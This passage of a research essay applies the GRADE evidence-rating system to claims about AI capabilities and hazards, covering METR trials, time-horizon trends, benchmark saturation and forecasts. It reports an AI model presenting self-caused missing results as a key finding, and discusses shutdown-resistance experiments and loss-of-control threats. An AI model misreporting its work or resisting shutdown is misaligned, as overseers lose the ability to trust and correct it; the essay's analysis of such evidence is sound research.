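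Estimates of the later effect depend on assumptions about the missing tasks. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reports METR's overall speedup as 6% and calculates a speedup of about 20% using values chosen to favour a large effect. It presents neither figure as a best guess.

Each of METR's alternatives has a drawback. Shorter, more intense experiments at higher pay might persuade more people to comply. Fixed tasks would stop developers from holding work back, but the tasks would no longer be their own. Having each developer use AI for everything or for nothing would remove selection bias among tasks but worsen it among developers. In May 2026 METR described surveys as useful but flawed, because people have trouble answering complex questions about quantities. In the 2025 trial, developers misjudged AI's effect on their speed by 39 percentage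 points. Data from everyday use are plentiful and cheap, but they come from people who chose to adopt AI tools.

### What the 2025 rating was worth a year later

The original result and its rating still hold for the tools of early 2025, since researchers could reanalyse the same 246 tasks today and find the same slowdown. But a reader in 2026 who asks whether AI slows developers down means the AI they could use now, and the intervention in the trial is out of date for that question.

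A reviewer could rate three versions of the claim like this:

| Claim about experienced open-source developers | July 2025 | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| The tools of early 2025 slow them down | Moderate | Moderate |
| Current tools slow them down | Moderate | Very low |
| Current tools speed them up | The trial pointed the other way | Moderate |

The second claim drops two levels because the tools changed. The third starts at high because the follow-up was randomised, and drops one level to moderate because both intervals include no effect. A reviewer need not rate it down further for the missing tasks, since their absence makes the speedup look smaller. The moderate rating fits METR's wording fairly well. METR was not using GRADE, but it wrote that late-2025 AI "likely" accelerated developers, and "likely" is the word Core GRADE suggests for moderate certainty. METR was much less sure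 about the size of the speedup, and a panel that needed to know whether it exceeded, say, 20% would have to rate that claim low or very low.

So GRADE gives sensible answers if somebody rates the evidence again. But a rating printed in 2025 stays in print with no warning that it has lapsed. The participant who wrote about the trial thought it would be a mistake to still cite the result three months later, and a WHO panel can take longer than that to write a guideline.

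### Old evidence about drugs and microbes

Most drug trials go out of date slowly because the drug stays the same. A steroid tested twenty years ago is the same molecule today. When a trial does become dated, it is usually because the setting has changed. For example, doctors now diagnose multiple sclerosis by different criteria and have other treatments for it, so reviewers treat the older trials with some caution.

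Evidence about treatments for infections can go out of date much faster, as it did during the pandemic. Trials in 2020 and 2021 showed that certain antibody drugs, including sotrovimab, reduced deaths from covid-19, and the WHO recommended them. Then the omicron variant spread. Its spike protein, the part of the virus that the antibodies bind to, had changed, and the drugs neutralised it much less well in laboratory tests. Nobody had run a trial against the new variant, but the WHO's panel judged the old trials to be only very indirect evidence and made strong recommendations against using the drugs.

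The panel could move that fast because a cheap laboratory test measured the step that had to work for the drug to save lives. Influenza vaccine makers depend on similar tests when they update the strains, since nobody repeats the large trials every year. AI evaluators could use a short test in the same way. If a new model gives far more accurate laboratory advice than the models in the novice trial, as Rodriguez and colleagues found for 2026 models, that result is enough to mark the trial as out of date, even though it doesn't show how much better novices would do with the new model.

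Medical devices are a closer match to AI, because their makers keep improving them. Blood sugar sensors for people with diabetes lasted a few days when regulators first approved them in the late 1990s. They now last for weeks or months, and some control an insulin pump. Guideline panels have alternated between excluding studies of obsolete sensors and including them at a lower rating. Reviewers of AI research often couldn't exclude studies of obsolete models, because the AI models in a trial with human participants are usually obsolete by the time it is published, and excluding every such trial would leave little to review.

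When a virus mutates, it usually makes a drug less effective, so old trials overstate the benefit. Old tests of AI usually understate what current models can do, because new models are usually more capable. A finding that a model can find a flaw in an operating system remains true when a better model arrives, but a finding that models give novices little help in the laboratory may stop being true at any release. Reassuring results about ability therefore need re-rating sooner than alarming ones. This rule doesn't apply to how models behave, which can get better or worse from one version to the next, or to harms that new safeguards might prevent.

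Evidence may also be ageing faster than it used to. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looked at how much AI speeds up the company's research. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval from about 1.3 to 3 times. If that is right, a test result now stays current for about half as long. Outsiders can't check the estimate closely because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The estimate also relies partly on an index of benchmark scores, which are an indirect measure of what people want to know.

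### Test scores as stand-ins for real work

The index is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. It is made by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Epoch has also tested models on its own work, such as planning research, analysing data and designing graphics, and graded them by the standards it applies to employees. Comparing those grades with the index gives a rare check on whether benchmark scores follow real performance.

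In October 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 were about level on both measures. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reported index scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Fable 5.1, and *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that both models met 65% of the criteria on Epoch's own work. In November, their successors again roughly tied on the index but differed on work tasks. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Kelly Hong, 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on these tasks, and Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points more. None of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task.

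This is a small comparison at one organisation, and a different employer might see a different gap. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology, but found it weak at software engineering. So even tests built from realistic work rank the same two models differently. A total score can hide these differences. On the index, GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by two points overall and set a record in mathematics, but trailed it by three in software engineering (164 against 167).

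The Epoch researchers give several reasons why models do better on benchmarks than at real work. Benchmark makers often design their tests to separate new models from old ones, and rarely to compare models with people. They favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models for them. Epoch's own percentages also need care, because a model that meets 65% of the criteria hasn't done 65% of the job. The criteria it met may have been the easy ones, and an employee who submitted any such piece of work would have had to revise it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models it was studying.

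Freelance work shows a wider gap. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects, from architecture to video editing, and human judges decide whether the results are at least as good as a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects when the benchmark came out, and that Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%, about double the 8.3% of Opus 4.8. A reader who knew only that the best models answer about 95% of a set of PhD-level science questions correctly would have expected a higher figure. But the freelance figure rose more than sixfold, so a reader who relied on the first result would soon have underestimated the agents.

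Evidence about hazards involves one more step, from performance on real work to harm. In the kidney example, a benchmark score corresponds to the phosphate level, a test on real work to bone density, and harm to the fracture. Medicine learned to distrust stand-ins because trials that went on to measure the real outcome often had disappointing results. AI researchers have begun to compare benchmark scores with performance on real work, but they can't make a similar comparison for catastrophic misuse, so a reviewer has little basis for deciding whether lowering the rating by one level is enough.

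### Benchmarks that run out of room

A benchmark is saturated when the best models get nearly everything right. It can still identify weak models, but it no longer separates the strong ones. The best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on FrontierMath's hardest tier, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, and 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting security flaws. The model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, so that benchmark is not yet saturated.

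Once a model scores 98% on a test, its successor can gain at most two points, however much more capable it is. The score also looks more precise when it can no longer show much improvement. By Miller's formula, the margin of error on 100 independent questions shrinks from about 10 points at a score of 50% to less than 3 at 98%.

The loss of information becomes visible when researchers convert scores into an estimate of ability. METR converts them into a time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In March, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR's set of tasks was nearly saturated. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. A GRADE reviewer would call this wide interval imprecision, but running the same tasks again wouldn't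 narrow it much, because the test contains too few tasks that the model finds hard.

A benchmark may also saturate well below 100%. The limit on SWE-bench Verified may be about 84%, so a plateau near that score could easily be mistaken for a plateau in ability.

For a hazard claim, a full score is strong evidence that a model is at least as capable as the test requires, but it is no evidence of how much more capable the model is. A regulator who had set a danger line at 90% on ExploitBench would know that GPT-6 Astra had crossed it, but would need another test to find out whether the next model was twice as dangerous.

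Testers respond by replacing the tasks, which breaks the comparison with older results. Epoch dropped a simple chart-making task from its set because Fable 5.1 could usually do it at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Each task that AI masters leaves the set, so the average covers different tasks over time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, METR's November update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

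Models still do badly on open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Automatically graded tests therefore give better coverage of the skills models have mastered than of those they haven't, and near-perfect scores may describe only the easy part of a job. But some hazards require only that part. An attacker can check automatically whether a program breaks into a computer, so a saturated benchmark may be a fairly close stand-in for that hazard.

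### One or two levels are too few

In medicine, a deduction of one or two levels for indirectness is usually enough. With AI the same range has to cover gaps of very different sizes:

| What researchers tested | What the panel asks about | Likely deduction |
|---|---|---|
| A model, with company staff as users | The same model, used by the public | None or one level |
| A model released last month | Its next minor version | One level |
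| Coding tools of early 2025 | Coding tools of late 2026 | Two levels |
| Today's models in laboratory scenarios | Highly autonomous systems with no tested predecessor | Two levels |

The deductions are inferences from Core GRADE's advice, and a reviewer might dispute any of them. But the last two rows would be hard to rate differently. Both lose two levels, even though the cases are very different. The new coding tool does the same job for the same people, and anyone can test it. For the autonomous systems, there is nothing to test, and every element of the question has changed.

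A defender of GRADE might answer, as Guyatt and colleagues do, that indirect evidence deserves credit even across large gaps. Their example is a review comparing two kinds of heart valve in dialysis patients, which had only very low-certainty direct evidence on bleeding. Patients with mechanical valves have to take long-term blood thinners, so the reviewers turned to five trials of the blood thinner warfarin in other populations, which showed about three times as much bleeding as with a placebo (interval 1.46 to 6.13). After one deduction for indirectness, this evidence was rated moderate certainty, higher than the direct evidence. Guyatt and colleagues add that even very low-certainty evidence is better than none, and that recommendations labelled "expert opinion" mostly depend on indirect evidence that the panel never named.

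The second point applies unchanged to AI assessments. When experts say that a future system may escape control, they are usually reasoning from evidence such as shutdown experiments or the behaviour of current agents, and the assessment would serve readers better if it named that evidence and described how it differs from the case being predicted. The valve example is less helpful, because it relied on warfarin thinning the blood in much the same way in everyone, which doctors had decades of experience to confirm. Researchers disagree about whether anything similarly constant holds for AI systems far beyond present ones. Guyatt and colleagues also describe how indirect evidence misled doctors early in the pandemic, when results from other conditions encouraged them to use hydroxychloroquine and ivermectin against covid-19. Trials could settle that question within months, but a panel that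 rates today's shutdown experiments as low-certainty evidence about future systems has no comparable trial to wait for.

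## Trends, models and forecasts where no trial exists

Health panels also have to answer questions that no trial can settle, such as how likely a stroke patient is to have a second stroke, or how common neck pain is in a country where nobody has counted the cases. GRADE has separate guidance for questions about prognosis and for estimates from mathematical models. These questions don't need a control group, so they are closer to claims about future AI than questions about treatments are.

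### Following a group over time

When reviewers rate evidence about prognosis, they say how sure they are that the true probability of a future event is close to the estimate. In *Use of GRADE for assessment of evidence about prognosis*, Iorio, Spencer and colleagues (2015) start cohort studies, which follow a group of people over time, at high certainty. They usually trust trials less for this purpose, because trials exclude many of the patients the question is about. In a review of patients on blood thinners, there were 1.80 bleeds per 100 patients a year in small and medium-sized trials, 2.68 in large observational studies and 3.09 in large trials.

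The five reasons for rating down still apply. Suppose a cancer programme offers close follow-up to anyone whose yearly risk is above 10 per 1,000. Men with Barrett's oesophagus, a condition that can lead to cancer, had a risk of 10.2 per 1,000, with an interval from 6.3 to 16.4. The interval includes the threshold, so reviewers rate down for imprecision. For patients with only a short stretch of the oesophagus affected, the interval was 3.0 to 5.2, entirely below the threshold, so they do not rate down for it.

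AI evaluators test leading models one after another as companies release them. This resembles a cohort study, except that a cohort study follows the same patients throughout and each new model is a different system. Iorio and colleagues also ask for a representative sample with complete follow-up, but METR measures only public models and sometimes skips a release.

A harder problem is that a prognosis assumes future patients will fare much like past ones. Iorio and colleagues rated down the evidence in a review of second strokes partly because diagnosis and treatment had changed over the 50 years the studies spanned. With AI, the panel wants to predict how things will change over time.

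### Rating the output of a mathematical model

To predict change, a panel needs a mathematical model, meaning a rule for getting from past data to future values. *GRADE Guidelines 30* (Brozek, Canelo-Aybar and colleagues, 2021) explains how to rate the outputs of such models. It defines models broadly, from large simulations of epidemics to a single equation that multiplies a drug's relative effect by a patient's baseline risk. By that definition, multiplying the novice trial's risk ratio by a guessed rate of successful biological attacks is also a model.

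One of their examples is close to the AI case. Toxicologists sometimes use models to estimate how poisonous a substance is before anyone has made it. They can do this partly because they have measured the toxicity of similar substances.

Brozek and colleagues advise reviewers to begin by describing the ideal model for the question, so that the available data do not dictate its design. Reviewers then build a model, adapt an existing one, or compare several, and rate each output on the usual GRADE domains. Risk of bias covers the credibility of the model and the certainty of its inputs. If changing an input would noticeably change the output, the certainty of that input limits the certainty of the inputs overall, so an estimate that depends on one high-certainty input and one low-certainty input has low-certainty inputs overall.

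Egger, Johnson and colleagues (2018), in *Developing WHO guidelines*, advise panels not to base a recommendation on a model that makes implausible assumptions, lacks adequate validation, or gives predictions that vary widely over the plausible range of its inputs. Of the 151 modellers and users of models they surveyed, 60% thought that modelling can sometimes provide the same level of evidence as empirical research, but respondents warned against using it "to cover up" for missing studies.

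### Back pain in five countries

The Global Burden of Disease study estimates how common diseases are in 204 countries and territories, using models to fill gaps in the data. In *Certainty of the Global Burden of Disease 2019 Modelled Prevalence Estimates*, Muñoz Laguna, Puhan and colleagues (2023) used the 2021 guidance to rate 15 of these estimates, covering low back pain, neck pain and knee osteoarthritis in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Spain and Switzerland.

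Every estimate started at high certainty and lost two levels for risk of bias, one for the structure of the models and one for the inputs. Of the 72 input studies, 49 did not specify where on the body the pain had to be. Six estimates lost another level because the country had no study of that condition, and two lost one for unexplained variation. Seven of the 15 estimates ended at low and eight at very low.

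The models' uncertainty intervals were narrow however few studies there were. Australia had no input study of neck pain, yet the model estimated its prevalence at 1.3% to 1.5% over three decades, with intervals that stayed within 1.0% to 1.9%. The estimate for Swiss back pain fell from 19.1% to 15.0% between 2016 and 2019, years in which Switzerland had no input study. A reader who judged certainty from the intervals alone would have trusted these figures far too much. A narrow uncertainty band around an AI trend can mislead readers in the same way.

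Reviewers do not yet agree on how to apply the guidance. *Benefits and harms of annual, biennial, or triennial breast cancer mammography screening* (Canelo-Aybar, Posso and colleagues, 2021) started 11 modelling studies at the rating of their lowest-rated main input instead of at high, and its final rating of the evidence was very low for every comparison. *Presymptomatic, asymptomatic and post-symptomatic transmission of SARS-CoV-2* (Mugglestone, Ratnaraja and colleagues, 2022) gave modelling studies no overall rating, on the grounds that no validated method existed. Muñoz Laguna and colleagues say that nobody knows how valid GRADE is for estimates like theirs.

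### A projection checked against the outcome

Enough time has passed to compare a projection based on METR's time horizons with what happened, which is rare in this field. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how staff estimate the time a human expert would need for each task, fit a curve that predicts an AI agent's chance of success from that length, and find the task length at which the chance is 50%.

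In March 2025 the longest horizon was about one hour, and horizons had been doubling roughly every seven months. If that trend had continued for 20 months, the longest horizon in November 2026 would have been 2^(20/7), or about seven, hours. That month, Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. Going from one hour to 27 takes about 4.75 doublings, so the horizon doubled every 20 ÷ 4.75 = 4.2 months on average. METR estimates that horizons now double about every 3.6 months.

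The seven-month projection was therefore too low by a factor of almost four. Egger and colleagues would want to know whether a model had passed a check like this before a panel relied on it, and this one failed. But the check compares results from two sets of tasks, so the change of tasks may partly explain the failure.

Iorio and colleagues describe a similar problem with hepatitis C in dialysis patients. The studies they looked at all used an older blood test that detects fewer infections than a newer one, so they treat the old infection rates as indirect evidence about the rates doctors would find now.

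In AI, evaluators can run an older model on the new tasks. Suppose the model that had a one-hour horizon in March 2025 would have a horizon of only half an hour on the new set. Growth from half an hour to 27 hours implies a doubling time of about 3.5 months. If the older model's horizon on the new tasks were two hours, the doubling time would be about 5.3 months. The seven-month projection would hold only if that horizon were about 3.7 hours.

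METR made this kind of comparison when it enlarged its task set from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 of the 33 models METR had measured before, and attributed the changes mainly to the new tasks and random noise. Some of the other models were no longer available, or were too far behind the leaders to affect the trend.

The 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, came from the older tasks. Doubling every seven months would have given about three hours by then, which is below the lower end of that estimate's interval. The projection was therefore already too low on the older tasks, so the new tasks alone can't explain the gap.

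### How firm the numbers are

Several analysts have checked how much METR's figures depend on its methods. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examines the human completion times, which METR's analysis treats as exact. Some of these times come from only a few attempts, and some are guesses because no human finished the task. An error in them as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, because an error that affects all tasks alike shifts the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope.

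ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used stronger experts to time the harder tasks. If it had, the long tasks would look shorter than they are, and the true growth would be faster than the chart shows.

The factor of 2.3 also affects the check above. If only the November figure was too high by that factor, the correct figure would be about 12 hours instead of 27, still well above the projected seven. If the March 2025 figure was also too low by the same factor, the doubling time would be about 8.5 months and the old projection would look about right. Errors that large in opposite directions are unlikely, but they are possible because the task sets differ.

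The time-horizon scale is uneven too. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people two minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. An AI system that goes from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one has therefore improved much less than one that goes from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. Above 30 minutes the relation is close to a straight line, so the growth since March 2025 falls in the more even part of the scale. Fithian's data do not include the tasks that METR added in November.

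Choices in the analysis affect time horizon estimates more for the newest AI systems. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting a single mistake cut the newest systems' horizons by up to 20%, and older systems' by less. On its own, a 20% cut is only about a third of a doubling.

### Rating the trend

A panel could treat the time horizon trend as a very simple mathematical model, with the current horizon and the doubling time as inputs. Certainty would depend on how far ahead the claim extends and how much the answer changes with the doubling time. The ratings below are inferences from GRADE's guidance, and all concern public AI systems working on the kind of checkable software task METR currently uses.

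| Claim | Certainty | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| The longest horizon exceeds an eight-hour working day | Moderate | Still true if the estimate is 2.3 times too high, but many of the human times are guesses |
| Horizons have doubled faster than every seven months since March 2025 | Moderate | The task set changed |
| The longest horizon will pass 40 hours by the end of 2027 | Moderate | False only if the doubling time slows to about two years |
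| The longest horizon will pass 2,000 hours, a working year, by the end of 2028 | Very low | True at 3.6 months per doubling, false at seven |

The 40-hour claim requires growth from 27 hours, a little over half a doubling, within 13 months. That would take two months at the current pace of 3.6 months per doubling, and four at the old pace of seven. The 2,000-hour claim requires more than six doublings, which would end in autumn 2028 at the current pace and in summer 2030 at the old one. The result depends on the doubling time, which has changed within the last two years, and Egger and colleagues advise against basing recommendations on models of this kind.

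Epidemiologists have seen the same pattern in models of how HIV treatment would affect new infections. Egger and colleagues describe a comparison in which several models gave broadly similar projections for the short term but diverged over the long term.

All four claims are about software tasks with checkable answers, but a panel usually wants to know about something broader. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a clear acceleration on several measures, apparently starting when companies released reasoning models in 2024, but warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to verify. Developers train AI through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best where software can check success.

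Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's use of AI. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the extrapolated task length was 33 times what OpenAI reported and 41 times what Google reported. The comparison is imperfect because Naam had to infer METR-style horizons from an index of benchmark scores, and work inside a company is messier than a test. Even so, a gap this large would justify rating down by two levels any claim that generalises from METR's tasks to real research work.

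### Do the reasons for rating up transfer?

Rating up is rare in prognosis. *Patient-related prognostic factors for function and pain after shoulder arthroplasty*, a systematic review, notes that GRADE's guidance on prognostic factors reports finding no review that required rating up.

**Large effects.** Iorio and colleagues give an example from mild haemophilia, a bleeding disorder. On average, 2% to 5% of patients develop antibodies that block their treatment. Among patients with certain mutations, the risk is probably above 30%, and the lower end of the interval is about 20%. Reviewers would otherwise rate the evidence very low, but they may raise the rating because nearly all of these patients would choose a different drug at any risk within the interval. Reviewers can raise the rating of an AI result for the same reason when it is far beyond the threshold that matters. In the table above,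 the working-day claim would hold despite a large error because 27 hours is more than three times the eight hours in a working day.

A smooth gradient over time can also raise certainty in prognosis. Only one study measured the risk of a second stroke at two years, but Iorio and colleagues trust its result more because it fell very close to the curve through the results for other years. Similarly, a noisy time-horizon estimate for one AI system gains support if the systems released before and after it fit the trend. A forecast for a future system, however, has data only from earlier systems, whereas the two-year stroke figure had data on both sides. The guidance doesn't raise certainty for points beyond the end of the curve.

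The growth of AI's capabilities with computing power looks more like a true dose-response gradient. But historically, the AI systems that used more computing power also came later and had better training methods and more data. These could confound the gradient, as smoking did in the studies of coffee and pancreatic cancer. Developers can avoid this by training one design at several sizes and changing nothing else, a degree of control that doctors don't have over patients. A gradient from such an experiment would be good evidence that computing power causes the improvement.

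It would be much weaker evidence about a dose that nobody has tried. No doctor would extend the line from the radiotherapy example to doses that kill the patient. There are reasons to expect the AI curve to bend up and reasons to expect it to bend down. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a post on the LessWrong forum from early 2026, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of developers' computing. A company that uses 1% of its computing for reinforcement learning can increase that amount a hundredfold without buying more chips, but only once. Growth of ten times a year is a doubling every 3.6 months. METR reported the same pace in November, so growth had not slowed by then.

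The curve could also steepen if AI does a growing share of the research that improves AI. Past data cannot show which effect will be stronger, because they come from a period when neither was strong.

**Biases that work against the result.** Iorio and colleagues saw no theoretical basis for rating up for this reason in prognosis, and Brozek and colleagues knew of no real example in modelling. AI testing may provide one. METR's human times come only from successful attempts. When ErnestScribbler accounted for failed attempts, the horizons rose by 28% to 47%. Leaving out failed attempts therefore makes the evidence look weaker than it is for a claim that AI can handle tasks of at least a certain length. But a panel would have to be fairly sure that no larger bias ran the other way, such as cheating that the graders missed.

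### Harms without a precedent

Prognosis needs past cases and a model needs credible inputs, but there is little of either for extinction or permanent loss of control. In 2024 the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. They considered three ways to justify a probability. The first is to count similar events, as an insurer counts accidents among similar drivers, but no set of similar events exists for extinction by AI. The second is to calculate the probability from a well-tested theory, as physicists sometimes can, but no such theory covers future AI. The third is personal judgement, and in their view expressing a guess as a number does not make it more reliable.

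In GRADE's terms, the first route is roughly a cohort study and the second is roughly a credible mathematical model. GRADE has no starting level of certainty for the third.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that a good record on ordinary questions shows skill at judging very rare events. Arithmetic supports them. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% a year and another at 0.01%. The first gives a 90% chance of ten years without a catastrophe, and the second gives 99.9%. Ten such years would therefore give hardly any reason to prefer the second, although their annual forecasts differ a hundredfold. It would take about 300 years without a catastrophe for the record to favour the second by 20 to 1.

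The argument is strongest against a single probability of extinction. It is weaker against forecasts of the steps that would have to come first, some of which happen often enough to check within a year or two. A government that refuses to use any probability still has to decide how much to spend on prevention, and that decision will imply one. Forecasters who state their numbers and reasons at least let others find their mistakes.

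### How forecasters have done

Forecasts of AI progress give some idea of what such checks show. On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon on METR's software tasks would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, but Cotra went higher because growth might have sped up. Within weeks Claude Opus 4.6 was halfway to 24 hours. In March Cotra called the forecast much too conservative and wrote that it was no longer very plausible that AI agents would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress.

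METR's November figure of up to 27 hours was close to Cotra's January forecast and inside its range, but it came from new and harder tasks. Cotra had forecast a result on the old tasks, which could no longer measure the best AI systems. The match therefore doesn't show that the original forecast was better than the correction. Cotra made a precise forecast and was open about its uncertainty, but the tasks changed before anyone could score it properly.

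Forecasts of more distant events can change a lot in response to one piece of news. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, the forecaster who expected this soonest gave it a 50% chance of happening before 2029. In November, all of them expected it in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They had revised their forecasts because of METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic was making progress.

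Forecasters should revise their forecasts when new evidence arrives. The size of a revision also tests how much an input matters, much like the test Brozek and colleagues ask modellers to run. Here one input, METR's estimate, moved the forecast by a year or more, so the forecast can be no more certain than that estimate. The estimate has a wide interval and depends partly on evidence that outsiders can't see, so a reviewer would probably rate its certainty as low and rate the forecast no higher.

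Lifland and colleagues wrote that progress was running ahead of *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of fast AI development. Eleven days later, Naam wrote that *AI 2027* overstated the length of real tasks AI could do by a factor of more than 100. Both could be right, since Lifland and colleagues compared the speed of research and Naam compared the length of tasks. GRADE would rate these as separate outcomes, whereas a panel that asked only whether AI was ahead of the scenario would get two confident and opposite answers.

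### Probabilistic risk assessment

Engineers have long estimated the risk of accidents that have rarely or never happened. In probabilistic risk assessment, analysts at a nuclear plant list the sequences of events that could damage the reactor core and estimate how likely each one is. They can do this without a long record of damaged cores because they have failure rates for pumps, valves and generators.

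*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version of the method for general-purpose AI. Assessors examine the AI system's capabilities, its knowledge and what it can act on, and trace how each could lead to harm in society. They then place the likelihood and severity of each harm in a broad band, such as an order of magnitude, and write down their evidence and assumptions. A workbook combines the results into a report card.

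Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with engineering fails in some respects. Analysts can't break a neural network into parts with known failure rates. An AI system may also fail in ways its designers did not foresee, and they compare it to a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. For events with no history, the bands come from structured judgement instead of data.

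Narayanan and Kapoor's objection therefore still applies to the parts of such an assessment that rest on judgement alone. A likelihood band is more honest than a precise percentage, but it is still a guess. The method does record which parts rest on judgement, such as the number of people who would attempt a biological attack. A GRADE reviewer could rate each input separately, report the likelihood band and the certainty side by side, and apply Brozek and colleagues' rule that certainty in the result can be no higher than certainty in the weakest input to which the result is sensitive. For loss of control over systems that nobody has built, that limit would almost certainly be very low.

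The method may be more useful for comparing safeguards than for estimating total risk. Nuclear engineers use it to find where an extra safety measure would help most. If every path to a harm includes a particular step, a safeguard that halves the chance of that step without affecting the others halves the risk of the harm, whether that risk is one in a hundred or one in a million. An experiment could measure that relative effect, and GRADE could rate it in the usual way. To decide whether the safeguard was worth its cost, a government would still need a rough estimate of the total risk.

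## What a very low rating would tell governments

If an international panel applied GRADE to AI hazards unchanged, a few claims that extend a measured trend by a year or so might reach moderate certainty. Most claims about systems that nobody has built would receive a very low rating, so a government would learn little from the ratings about which of those hazards deserve attention.

### A scale with a floor

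A rating that starts at high falls to very low after three one-level deductions, and further deductions don't change it. The table applies GRADE's usual deductions to three hazard claims and adds a pundit's guess for comparison. The deductions are inferences, and another reviewer might change any of them by a level.

| Claim | Evidence | Levels lost | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2028, AI agents will do software tasks that take people a year | A measured trend whose pace has changed | 3 (two for the unstable doubling time, one for the new task set) | Very low |
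| Models of 2028 will greatly help novices do laboratory work on viruses | A randomised trial of 2025 models | 4 (two for imprecision, two for the newer models) | Very low |
| Highly autonomous systems will resist shutdown in real use | Laboratory experiments on today's models | 4 (two for indirectness, one for test awareness, one for selective publication) | Very low |
| AI will bankrupt most banks by 2030 | A pundit's opinion | None to count | No rating, or very low if the format requires one |

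Researchers spent months on the trial and METR has measured the trend for years, but a reader of the last column could not distinguish either from the guess. Having so much evidence share the lowest rating also weakens the incentive to do better research. If a larger trial reduced the downgrade for imprecision from two levels to one, the novice claim would lose three levels instead of four, and its rating would still be very low.

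Health researchers have already run into this problem. Rehfuess and Akl (2013), in *Current experience with applying the GRADE approach to public health interventions*, interviewed people who had used GRADE on subjects such as vaccination, housing and rural health workers. Of the 15 who gave detailed accounts, 12 reported difficulties. Many objected that GRADE starts every non-randomised study at a low rating. It therefore can't distinguish measures with reasonable evidence, such as studies that track an outcome many times before and after a change, from measures with weaker evidence. These users feared this would mislead policymakers and discourage researchers from doing the best study possible. All the users still valued GRADE for making judgements systematic and open.

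GRADE's own public health group discussed this complaint in *Challenges in applying the GRADE approach in public health guidelines* (Hilton Boon, Thomson and colleagues, 2021). The paper reports that the guidance allows some non-randomised designs to reach moderate certainty, but that nobody had yet identified a convincing example. Ratings of AI claims would probably cluster at the low end even more, because public health panels at least study programmes that exist.

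### "Very low" heard as "unlikely"

A very low rating leaves open whether the true effect is larger or smaller than the estimate, so a hazard could be far worse than estimated. But in ordinary speech, "very low certainty that AI will cause a catastrophe" sounds like "AI is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe".

Rehfuess and Akl's interviewees understood terms such as "low-quality evidence" and "weak recommendation" in different ways. GRADE's developers now use "certainty" instead of "quality", and public health panels mostly write "conditional" instead of "weak". The change to "certainty" may have made ratings of hazards easier to misread, since the word is closer in meaning to "probability" than "quality" is.

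No study seems to have tested how officials would read a GRADE rating of an AI hazard, but lawmakers have already cited thin evidence as a reason not to regulate AI. In 2024 Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress opposed an AI safety bill in California partly because they saw "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause mass casualties. That may have been accurate, but having little evidence of such harm doesn't show that it is improbable.

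A panel could prevent much of the confusion by rating both the claim and its opposite. If it has very low certainty that a future system's risk exceeds some threshold, it can't have high certainty that the risk falls below it, because the same doubts about the estimate apply to both claims. Printing "very low certainty that the risk is serious" next to "very low certainty that the risk is minor" would make it hard to read a very low rating as a sign that the risk is small.

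### A small known risk and a large uncertain one

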